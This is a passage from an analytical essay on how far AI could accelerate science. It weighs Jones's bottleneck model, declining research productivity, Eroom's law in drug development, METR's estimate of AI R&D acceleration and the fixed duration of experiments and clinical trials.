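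This body of evidence is large, but it addresses a somewhat different question, because the study varied the people in a team and the model varies the machines. Jones acknowledges the difference in a footnote and holds that the same analytic principles apply. However, a weak co-author isn't the same as a slow step in an experiment. Co-authors also differ from one another far less than a human analyst differs from a data centre, so a value of θ that fits differences among people may not hold when one input improves a millionfold.

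Jones also argues that research often fails completely if one part fails, like a rocket without an engine. This supports a θ of zero or below, because there a single task at zero makes the whole average zero. It doesn't show that θ is as low as −1, and if θ were exactly zero there would be no cap. The argument is also a reason to distrust AI's test scores as a guide to research. An exam mark is an ordinary average, so an AI that gets 98% of the answers right does very well, but a 2% error rate could ruin a research project.

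In a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones used computing as an example of one important task that improved enormously. Jones said that the calculations a dollar can buy had grown about 10^17 times in five decades, while average productivity in the economy had only tripled. The first figure looks too high, since doubling every 18 months for 50 years gives about 10^10, but the argument works just as well with the lower number. Jones sees the same pattern in research. A large regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand takes a computer a minute or less, yet economists don't seem to be learning about the economy ten times faster than they did before statistical software.

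However, improving only a small share of tasks can produce the same result as a low θ. If θ were zero, so that there was no cap, and computing accounted for 3% of spending, making computing 10^10 times better would only double the rate of progress. The history of computing shows that a huge improvement in a narrow input has a limited effect, but we can't tell from it whether the effect was limited by strong bottlenecks or by the narrowness of the input. This distinction matters for AI, which could perform a much larger share of tasks than the calculator or the telescope did.

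Jones's example from biology is AlphaFold, which won its developers a Nobel Prize. For many proteins, it replaced slow laboratory work on crystals and frozen samples with a calculation, so computation turned out to be a good substitute for experiments in the narrow task of finding a protein's shape. But that task is one of many steps in developing a drug, and most of the work comes after it. Jones therefore expects AlphaFold to help without making the discovery of cancer drugs ten times faster.

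### Ways around a bottleneck

One reply to Jones is that AI will also do physical work. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes running laboratory equipment, and a robot that prepares samples takes over a human task just as a program that writes code does. In the model, this raises the automation share, and a tenfold gain depends most on that share. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a 2026 essay by Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, discusses laboratories in which AI proposes an experiment, controls the instruments, analyses the result and chooses the next measurement. DeBardeleben thinks they will be most useful where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardised, and much less useful for work that depends on rare observations, fieldwork or large shared facilities.

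Much of drug discovery is fairly easy to standardise, so robots could plausibly take over a good part of its bench work. But a robot that is no cheaper or faster than a technician adds little. Robots also can't shorten the wait for cells to grow. The model doesn't account for waiting separately, because in it more money always gets more of a task done.

A second reply is that researchers can reorganise the work. Jones's list of tasks is fixed, but people usually change how they work once one step becomes easy. They might use simulations to rule out most candidates and test only the best few, or choose an experiment that settles several questions at once. Better thinking would then reduce the need for the scarce input. However, in a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall noted that computing transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a high share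 of the important work, partly because new tools create new tasks for them.

The third reply is that bottlenecks can loosen over time. A laboratory can't replace its equipment in a month, but over ten years it can build different equipment, train different staff or develop a substitute for a slow test. Estimates of θ from existing teams are a weak guide to substitutes that nobody has invented yet. Budgets can also grow. In the model, progress rises in proportion to spending at first, so a field with a 2.25-fold gain from AI could reach tenfold if its budget also grew about 4.4 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a feedback loop in its model of AI research, where AI's contribution to the economy pays for more computing power and data, which then relieve the bottlenecks.

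These replies make it hard to accept the caps as permanent limits. But Jones presents the caps as estimates of what happens soon after a jump in AI, and the replies do less to weaken that claim. He adds that if discoveries get harder as a field advances, the longer-run gain will be smaller than the initial one. Amodei's period of 5 to 10 years is a problem for both sides, because it is long enough to build many automated laboratories but short compared with the decade it takes to develop a typical drug.

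### Mathematics, where the whole job fits in a computer

If the share of work that is automated matters as much as Jones says, AI should have its largest effects in fields where nearly all the work happens on a computer. He names pure mathematics and software as the most likely candidates, and drug development and particle physics as fields where gains could be modest even with superintelligence.

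Since then, AI systems have disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, grouped into 372 families of results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by a commercial version of ChatGPT.

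Mathematicians keep a better running record for a narrower problem. Their table lists the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. Between the start of 2026 and October 7, people and AI systems replaced records 192 times, improving 80 of the table's 126 entries. That was an abrupt rise from earlier years, though the historical log is incomplete, and DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused the whole increase.

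AI can do almost every step of this mathematical work, including the quick checking that Zitnik contrasted with slow tests in biomedicine. Many of the OpenAI proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. But DeBardeleben argues that the bottleneck is now reviewing the results and absorbing them into the rest of mathematics. Progress measured by proved theorems is now very much faster, but the gain in mathematicians' understanding is probably much smaller, because people still do a large share of the tasks it requires.

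### AI research, where computing power may be the limit

AI research also happens almost entirely on computers, but its experiments are expensive. Researchers have to train and test models to find out which ideas work, and each test uses scarce chips. This makes it a useful intermediate case between mathematics and biology.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal performance data, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls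 to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this finding very well. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks.

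The computing power that researchers use for experiments is the likeliest bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that METR's 80% gives AI credit for the effect of those purchases. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

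software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Research labour, which includes the work of both people and AI, has to grow about 3.5 times to double the rate of progress if nothing else increases. If computing power for experiments also doubles, doubling labour is enough. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration when growth in computing power is counted separately.

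Greenblatt's equation is a geometric average, which corresponds to θ = 0 in Jones's model. Enough extra labour could then produce any speed-up, even if computing power stayed fixed, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 66 times the labour. If θ were −1 and the two inputs kept the same weights, infinite labour with fixed computing power would give at most 2.2 times the progress, and doubling the rate would take 11 times the labour instead of 3.5. But computing power for experiments has probably grown too, and if both inputs double, progress doubles in either version. Figures for the growth of both inputs are therefore needed to tell which version fits the observed doubling.

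*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. It tested 20 AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. The models had 40 hours on a single high-end chip, as did 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each problem.

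Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing power used, kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

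Jones's basic model leaves this effect out, because in it, choosing experiments better doesn't make them more productive. In *TasteVal*, better choices had the same effect as faster chips, so intelligence partly relieved the bottleneck that limited it. That supports the reply that researchers can reorganise their work, at least where feedback is quick. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, while a biologist may wait months to learn whether an experiment was a good choice.

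Even if AI speeds up research, the pace may not keep increasing. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for AI research to accelerate without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training, a one-point gain on a broad index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since coding agents arrived is 9%, which is below that threshold but appears to be rising.

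### Whether the contrast with biology fits the model

The size of AI's effect in each field follows the order Jones's model would predict. AI has had its most dramatic effects in mathematics, where it can do nearly everything needed to prove a theorem. AI research at one leading company has perhaps doubled its pace, but its experiments have to share a limited supply of chips. In biology, Claude took less than a day to do the search that led to ART, the CRISPR-like enzyme system, but people then had to do all the laboratory work.

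This is only weak support for the model's numbers. Almost any theory would predict that AI helps most where it can do most of the work, so the order can't be used to estimate θ. Results also can't be compared directly across the fields, because a proved theorem, a benchmark score and a working treatment have no common unit. And AI companies can ease their bottleneck by buying more chips, but there is no close equivalent for a trial that must follow patients for years.

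A proper test would need an inventory of tasks in each field. Jones points to *PaperBench*, a benchmark that breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 graded tasks. The best AI of 2025 completed 21% of them, which gives a rough automation share for that kind of work at the time. No comparable inventory seems to exist for drug development, so any automation share for biology is a guess. With θ = −1 and infinitely productive machines, the maximum gain is about 6 times if we guess that 40% of human tasks are automated, and about 56 times if we guess 80%.

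## Whether research is getting harder

Jones's caps don't account for the possibility that a field's problems get harder once researchers have solved the easy ones. Economists have found something like this in computer chips, farming and medicine, where research effort has grown many times over while progress has stayed level or slowed. The number of researchers grew enormously over that period but their intelligence hardly changed, so these findings don't show that extra intelligence would add little, though people often cite them as evidence that it would.

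### Crowding, rising difficulty and cleverer researchers

Suppose 100 chemists are looking for a drug against the same target. Adding another 100 will probably less than double the number of good compounds they find, because some of them will repeat work that others are doing. This is called crowding, and it means that at any one time, each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Rising difficulty happens over time, because the chemists find the easy compounds early and each new one takes more work than the last. Diminishing returns to intelligence, a separate effect, would mean that each further increase in the chemists' ability helped less than the previous one.

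Economists often describe crowding and rising difficulty with one equation:

progress per year = *c* × *A*^φ × *S*^*m*

- *A* is the level reached so far, such as the number of transistors on a chip.
- *S* is the number of researchers.
- *m* measures crowding. If *m* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, and if it is 0.75, they make 1.7 times the progress.
- φ measures how past discoveries affect later ones. Above zero, each step makes the next one easier, and below zero it makes the next one harder.
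- *c* covers everything else, including how clever the researchers are.

Intelligence has no separate term here. Researchers in 2010 were about as intelligent as those in 1970, so comparing them doesn't show what cleverer researchers would have done. The 100 chemists might keep duplicating one another's work because none of them can see an answer that a cleverer chemist would find in a week. Crowding would then be severe, and the return to intelligence would be very high. In a field where researchers spend most of their time waiting for cells to grow, twice as many researchers could run twice as many experiments, but cleverer ones would add little.

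Differences between researchers are more direct evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the effects of rapid AI progress, points out that researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet the best in some fields can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers. This suggests a high return to ability, but some of the gap must come from luck, money and good colleagues, as with the citation scores of star physicists.

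### The fall in research productivity

Much of the debate goes back to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not Benjamin Jones, whose model supplied the caps.) They defined research productivity as progress per unit of research effort:

research productivity = yearly percentage growth / effective number of researchers

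The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of highly educated workers. If that average is $80,000 a year, an industry that spends $80 million a year on research has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half of the money goes to equipment.

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 35% growth a year. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. That is a little over 5% a year, or a halving every 13 years.

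Research productivity can fall fast even when each step is only slightly harder than the last, if there are many steps. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of chip density made the next one only about 15% harder, but the industry got through more than 20 doublings. In the whole economy, each doubling of productivity makes further growth about ten times harder. In the equation above, φ is about 0.8 for chips and about −2.4 for the economy.

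Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy illustrates the point with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields started at about 100 bushels and ended near 150, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, research got harder, even though the yearly gain in bushels stayed the same. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) also use American agriculture to reject the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, though they accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity.

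### Cancer and heart disease

The objection about percentages doesn't affect the medical results. Life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade, so Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved. For each disease, they multiplied its share of all deaths by the years a typical victim loses and by the percentage fall in its death rate. They then divided the result by the number of publications about the disease, as a measure of effort, counting all publications in one version and only reports of clinical trials in another.

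| Disease | Period | Growth in all publications | Fall in years saved per publication | Growth in trial reports | Fall in years saved per trial report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24-fold | 25-fold |

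Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one year by 2006.

These results are shakier than the ones for chips. For cancer as a whole, research productivity either barely fell or fell almost fivefold, depending on which publications count as effort. Publication counts can also overstate growth in effort, because scientists can publish more papers from the same amount of work. The cancer figures use five-year survival, which improves when doctors diagnose a tumour earlier, even if the patient dies at the same age. Wider breast cancer screening from the 1980s may therefore have exaggerated the gains of those years and made later research look less productive by comparison. Research productivity in cancer also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a field can get easier for a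 while.

### Eroom's law

The best-known evidence on drugs comes from Jack Scannell, a former neuroscientist and investment analyst. In 2012, he and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over 60 years, that is roughly a hundredfold decline. They called the pattern Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip) with the name spelled backwards. They proposed four causes:

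- "Better than the Beatles": a new drug has to improve on a growing catalogue of good, cheap old ones, as if every new song had to compete with the Beatles' records at almost no cost to the listener.
- The cautious regulator: each drug scandal since thalidomide has led to tighter requirements, which regulators rarely loosen.
- "Throw money at it": companies were used to high profits and responded to problems by adding staff and spending.
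- The brute-force bias: companies overestimated how much molecular biology and the rapid screening of huge numbers of compounds would improve a drug's chances in patients.

Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that he still considers these broadly right for the period up to 2010, but he would no longer single out the regulator, whose caution probably reflects what society wants. He says the number of drugs per billion dollars has stayed roughly flat since 2010. Bloom and colleagues' data on new drugs show a turn at about the same time. Approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to a fifth of their 1970 level by 2014.

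More recent figures don't show a clear recovery. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, above the average of 38 a year since 2007. About half were for rare diseases (Eglovitch 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). But Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of taking a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010. If those figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real increase is about 50%, since US consumer prices rose by nearly half over that period. Deloitte also estimates that companies earned a 7.0% return on this research in 2025, or 2.9% without the new drugs for obesity and diabetes.

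Scannell's flat series and Deloitte's rising costs don't necessarily conflict, because Deloitte follows large companies and Scannell's series counts approvals from the whole industry. In any case, 15 years without a further halving is a good reason not to treat Eroom's law as a fixed rule.

### What the explanations imply for AI

If researchers have used up the easy discoveries, AI will face the same harder problems that people do, and faster progress will bring those problems sooner. The Beatles problem would also get worse as AI succeeded, because each good drug it helped to create would eventually become a cheap generic that new drugs would have to improve on. Researchers could avoid this for a while by using AI on diseases that have no good treatment.

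The burden of knowledge is a more hopeful explanation. In 2009, Benjamin Jones documented that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. He argued that new researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and that each masters a shrinking share of what is known. On this view, the problems may be no harder, but people take longer to reach them. Jones now suggests that AI could overcome this limit because it can combine knowledge from many fields. Once a model is trained, every copy has the same broad knowledge without further study. If the burden of knowledge caused much of the fall in research productivity, AI could reverse part of that fall. AI would help less with skills that rarely appear in papers, such as keeping a difficult cell culture alive.

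Stricter standards of evidence would lower research productivity even if discoveries were as easy to make as ever. Better thinking can't change how much evidence a society demands, although a drug with a large benefit meets any standard more easily.

Wasteful spending and the brute-force bias are failures of judgement, so a better thinker might avoid them. But DNA sequencing, the analysis of protein structures and computational drug design all became far more efficient while the number of drugs per dollar fell. Scannell reasonably asks why AI should raise overall productivity when those tools did not, though the decline might have been steeper without them. He blames much of the decline on the poor predictive validity of laboratory and animal models (how well their results predict results in patients), and warns that AI trained on data from poor models will only produce wrong answers faster.

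Clancy lists several institutional causes that economists have proposed, including an ageing scientific workforce, companies' retreat from basic science and the use of citations to judge researchers. If these explanations are right, today's scientists could progress faster under different arrangements, without any increase in intelligence.

### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from economic growth, crop yields and other results. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a study first released in 2025, instead counted patents. They linked US patents to census records of all private companies with employees from 1977 to 2021, then tested four possible meanings of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find:

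- Patents per research dollar did not fall. They rose.
- Extra spending did not become less effective. A company that doubled its research spending got about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 40% more in the 2010s.
- Companies did not generally produce fewer patents for a given level of research. Only 2 of 18 statistical tests showed a clear long-term decline.
- The link between patents and growth did not weaken. When a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017.

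The part of growth that companies' own patents don't explain declined from the early 1990s onwards. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less between companies. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes the decline to markets becoming worse at shifting business to the most productive companies.

Lower-quality patents are unlikely to explain the result. According to Asterisk, companies produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, counting a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. But manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, while companies in information, management and professional services came to hold 66%. The results therefore probably apply more to computing than to medicine. Even the doubling figures are evidence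 of crowding, since a company that spends twice as much still gets far less than twice as many patents.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that the return on research spending in American manufacturing had doubled since the 1970s. It argues that research has become better at raising productivity, but that rivals' inventions now make each company's products obsolete sooner. A company's return can therefore be a poor measure of progress, since some of its gain is a rival's loss. Scannell describes a similar problem in cancer research, where high prices have drawn many companies to the same few targets.

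The dispute has an odd implication for AI. As Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, Bloom and colleagues' gloomier account makes a country of geniuses more useful, because a lack of research effort would then be what holds growth back. If Fort and colleagues are right, more researchers would leave the main obstacle in place. (One of Fort's co-authors works at the Economic Innovation Group.)

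In medicine, both accounts could be true at once. A company usually patents a molecule years before the trials in which most candidates fail, so patents per dollar could hold steady while approved drugs per dollar fell. The difficulty would then lie mostly in developing and testing a drug after the idea.

### Whether papers have become less disruptive

Researchers also dispute whether new work has become less disruptive. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the kind of measure that Wu, Wang and Evans applied to teams, in which a paper scores high if later authors cite it but not the work it built on. The average score fell steeply over six decades in every broad field.

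Critics think biases in the data explain much of the decline. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest score, because no later paper can be counted as citing the work it built on. Older papers are more likely to have missing references, so early science looks more disruptive than it was. Longer reference lists create a similar bias, since a later paper that cites more work is more likely to include one of the earlier works. Park's team replied that a meaningful decline remains even when they use the critics' data and leave out papers with no recorded references.

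Park also found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant from year to year while the total number of papers grew enormously. This matters more for AI than the average score does. It resembles the pattern in chips, where far more researchers produced the same rate of progress, and it fits Amodei's view that a few exceptional people make most of the major discoveries. But a shortage of new instruments and data would produce the same pattern, so the pattern can't show whether more talent would lead to more highly disruptive papers.

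Clancy reviews these and other measures and finds few exceptions to the rule that steady percentage growth takes ever more research effort. Clancy also notes that all the studies use stand-ins for ideas, because nobody knows how to count ideas directly.

### How long a tenfold rise in effort would last

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the whole economy halves every 13 years. If that continues, and AI raises effective research effort tenfold overnight, after which effort stays level, progress would start at ten times the old pace and fall back to it in about 43 years. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, and each doubling offsets 13 years of decline.

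This assumes that research gets harder as time passes, however much researchers discover. If it gets harder because they have already found the easier ideas, working at ten times the pace uses up those ideas ten times as fast. Research productivity then starts falling at a rate that would halve it in 1.3 years instead of 13. The decline slows as progress slows, but progress is back to its old pace after only 17 years. The table compares progress in the two cases, measured in years of progress at the pace before the jump.

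| Years since the jump | Pace if difficulty follows the calendar | Total progress | Pace if difficulty follows discovery | Total progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.5 times | 10 years' worth | 6.5 times | 8 years' worth |
| 5 | 7.7 times | 44 years' worth | 2.7 times | 24 years' worth |
| 10 | 5.9 times | 78 years' worth | 1.6 times | 35 years' worth |
| 17 | 4.0 times | 112 years' worth | 1.0 times | 43 years' worth |
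| 43 | 1.0 times | 169 years' worth | 0.4 times | 59 years' worth |

A single tenfold jump would achieve Amodei's 50 to 100 years' worth of progress within ten years if research gets harder as time passes, but would fall well short if it gets harder as discoveries accumulate. Both probably happen in medicine. Standards have become stricter over time, largely in response to scandals, and each success adds to the catalogue of old drugs. It is also uncertain how fast research productivity is declining. If it halved every nine years, as in Eroom's law, and research got harder with each discovery, ten years would bring only 28 years' worth of progress. If the flat trend since 2010 continued, ten years would bring 100 years' worth.

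### Research effort that keeps growing

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold. Each year, AI models become ten times more efficient to run, and the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. The paper therefore argues that once AI contributes as much research effort as people do, total effort would start to multiply every year rather than jump once.

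AI research effort that grew 25-fold a year would more than keep up with the rising difficulty in the example. If research gets harder as discoveries accumulate, 100 years' worth of progress makes it about 200 times harder. Sustaining a tenfold pace for a decade would therefore require about 2,000 times the original effort by the end, or growth of about 70% a year after the initial jump. If research productivity halved every nine years at the original pace of discovery, it would require about 22,000 times the effort. At 25-fold annual growth, AI effort would pass 2,000 times the human total in about two and a half years, and 22,000 times in just over three.

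The paper expects AI's growth to slow eventually from today's rate. It estimates that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as electricity supply, and that effective training computing power, which also counts better algorithms, would grow about fivefold a year over the next decade. If AI research effort also grew fivefold a year, it would still reach 2,000 times the total human research effort in under five years.

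The argument is weakest in how it measures effort. Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing total research spending by pay, so 2,000 times as many would mean 2,000 times the microscopes, mice and trial patients as well as 2,000 times the thinking, while more AI supplies only the thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that progress will be less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive, such as in drug development.

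Using US patent applications from 1968 to 2019, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) found that research equipment and research labour are poor substitutes for each other, and concluded that equipment, rather than ideas, is scarce. Their estimates correspond to a θ between about −0.43 and −0.25, a weaker bottleneck than the −1 in Jones's main examples. If equipment and materials account for a third of spending and their supply doesn't grow, even unlimited thinking would multiply effective research effort by at most 13 to 81, depending on θ.

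If research gets harder as discoveries accumulate, and research productivity halves every 13 years, a jump of that size would bring about 39 to 71 years' worth of progress in ten years. The upper part of that range overlaps with Amodei's forecast. If θ is −1, unlimited thinking could at most triple effective effort, and ten years would bring only about 18 years' worth of progress. Laboratories would presumably buy more equipment over a decade, which would raise all of these figures. But patents can come long before any trial in patients, so estimates based on them probably understate how much medicine depends on experiments.

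## Experiments that take a fixed time

Buying more incubators doesn't make the cells inside them divide faster. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, so growing a million of them from one edited cell takes 20 doublings, or nearly three weeks. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and the pups need another six to eight before they can breed, so each generation takes more than two months. Laboratory mice usually live for two to three years, and researchers who want to know whether a drug extends their lives have to wait for most of them to die. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, and a trial of a drug meant to slow it has to continue until the patients on a placebo have clearly declined, which typically takes about 18 months.

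Enrolling more people can sometimes shorten a trial. Suppose 3% of patients have a heart attack each year, and a trial needs to record 300 heart attacks. It can follow 5,000 people for two years or 10,000 for one. But if the drug's benefit takes two years to appear, a one-year trial will miss it, no matter how many people take part.

### Chains of experiments

The waiting adds up when experiments depend on one another. Suppose a team needs five rounds of mouse experiments, each lasting three months, and can't design a round until it has seen the results of the one before. The project takes at least 15 months. If 100 teams run projects like this at the same time, they complete 100 times as many projects, but each one still takes at least 15 months.

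A rich enough team could avoid some of the waiting by running every possible follow-up in advance. If each result could lead to any of four next experiments, running all five rounds at once would take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 experiments instead of five, and the team would get its answer in three months. A cleverer team that could rule out two of the four follow-ups each time would need only 31. Running the rounds at once doesn't work if a round uses something the previous one produced, such as a new strain of mouse, or if nobody can list the possible follow-ups beforehand.

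Better thinking can also shorten the chain of experiments. A team that needs two rounds instead of five saves nine months, even though the mice take just as long to grow. So when experiments take a fixed time, the return to intelligence depends mostly on how many of them a better thinker can skip or run early.

### Putting numbers on a research project

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much faster a whole project could go. It divides biomedical research into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming a hypothesis, designing the experiment, getting ethical approval and permits, carrying out the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and getting it published. It classes only carrying out the experiment as physical work, and the other eight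 tasks as cognitive.

They then searched the literature up to March 2025 and found 20 speed-up figures in 16 publications. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, a job that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. Another ran a standard comparison of gene activity in about 5 minutes instead of 10 to 12 hours. The gains in physical work were generally smaller. One robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, a 1.7-fold gain, though some other automated laboratories reported gains of 20-fold or more.

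Most of the figures were either below 3 or very high, meaning above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore modelled two levels of AI. They assumed that current systems, once widely used, would double the speed of both kinds of work. For future systems that need little or no supervision, they assumed a factor of 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work. Their formula is Amdahl's law expressed in units of time:

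total research time = compressible time / speed-up factor + fixed time

The example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are biological waiting time that nothing can shorten. The table gives the length of the project in months.

| | Laboratory work at today's speed | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
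| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking at today's speed | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2 times faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Thinking 100 times faster cuts that part of the project from 24 months to about a week, but the laboratory work still takes 12 months, so the whole project takes 12.2 months instead of 36, about three times as fast. Speeding up the laboratory work as well cuts the total to 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. The three fixed months were 8% of the original project and are 83% of this fastest version, so speeding up everything else further could save at most another 0.6 months.

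The tenfold gain depends heavily on the assumption that three months of the laboratory work are fixed. If six were fixed, the fastest version of the project would take 6.5 months, a 5.6-fold gain. If all 12 months of laboratory work were waiting time, the project would take 12.2 months with or without robots.

### The same formula for a drug

Three months of waiting may be realistic for a project that uses cell cultures, but a drug programme involves much more. Suppose a hypothetical programme lasts ten years, including six years of trials whose length can't change. Those six years are close to the average of 70 months that Sertkaya and colleagues found between the start of Phase 1 and the start of FDA review. If AI does the other four years of work 100 times faster, that work takes about two weeks. The whole programme then takes just over six years, which is about 1.7 times as fast. Infinitely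 fast AI would save only about two more weeks.

Six years is probably too high an estimate for the fixed part, because some of the time in trials goes to recruiting patients and preparing documents. If only three years were fixed and AI could speed up everything else, the overall speedup could be at most 3.3 times.

Running more programmes in parallel would produce more drugs, but companies still couldn't learn from one generation of drugs and finish the next within Amodei's 5 to 10 years. If researchers needed the first generation's trial results to design the second, they couldn't start the second until year six and would finish it in year twelve. The forecast is easier to believe for diseases that one round of good ideas could defeat than for those where researchers will have to learn from several rounds of failure in patients.

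### How far to trust the factors of 100 and 25

The factor of 25 for laboratory work is based largely on throughput figures. In one of the studies behind it, a robot chemist that handled 16 samples at a time ran 688 experiments in eight days. A person would have needed 344 days at half a day per experiment, so the robot was roughly 40 times as fast. But it ran 43 batches, or one every four and a half hours, and a person takes about that long to do a single experiment. The whole gain came from running 16 samples at once and working through the night.

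Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that robots save time mainly by running experiments in parallel and around the clock, yet their formula divides nine months of laboratory work by 25. That is reasonable if the nine months consist of many similar experiments that a robot could run together, but far too optimistic if each experiment depends on the last. Working at night shortens a chain of experiments that take a few hours each, because the next can start at 3 a.m., but it makes little difference when each takes three months.

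The cognitive category also includes time spent waiting for other people. According to the studies Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, ethical approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and a paper appears in a journal an average of 199 days after its preprint. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. Faster thinking doesn't shorten these delays unless committees and journals change how they work. If the 199-day delay remained, the fastest version of the 36-month project would take about ten months instead of 3.6. But other researchers can read the preprint in the meantime, so the delay doesn't have to hold up the next experiment.

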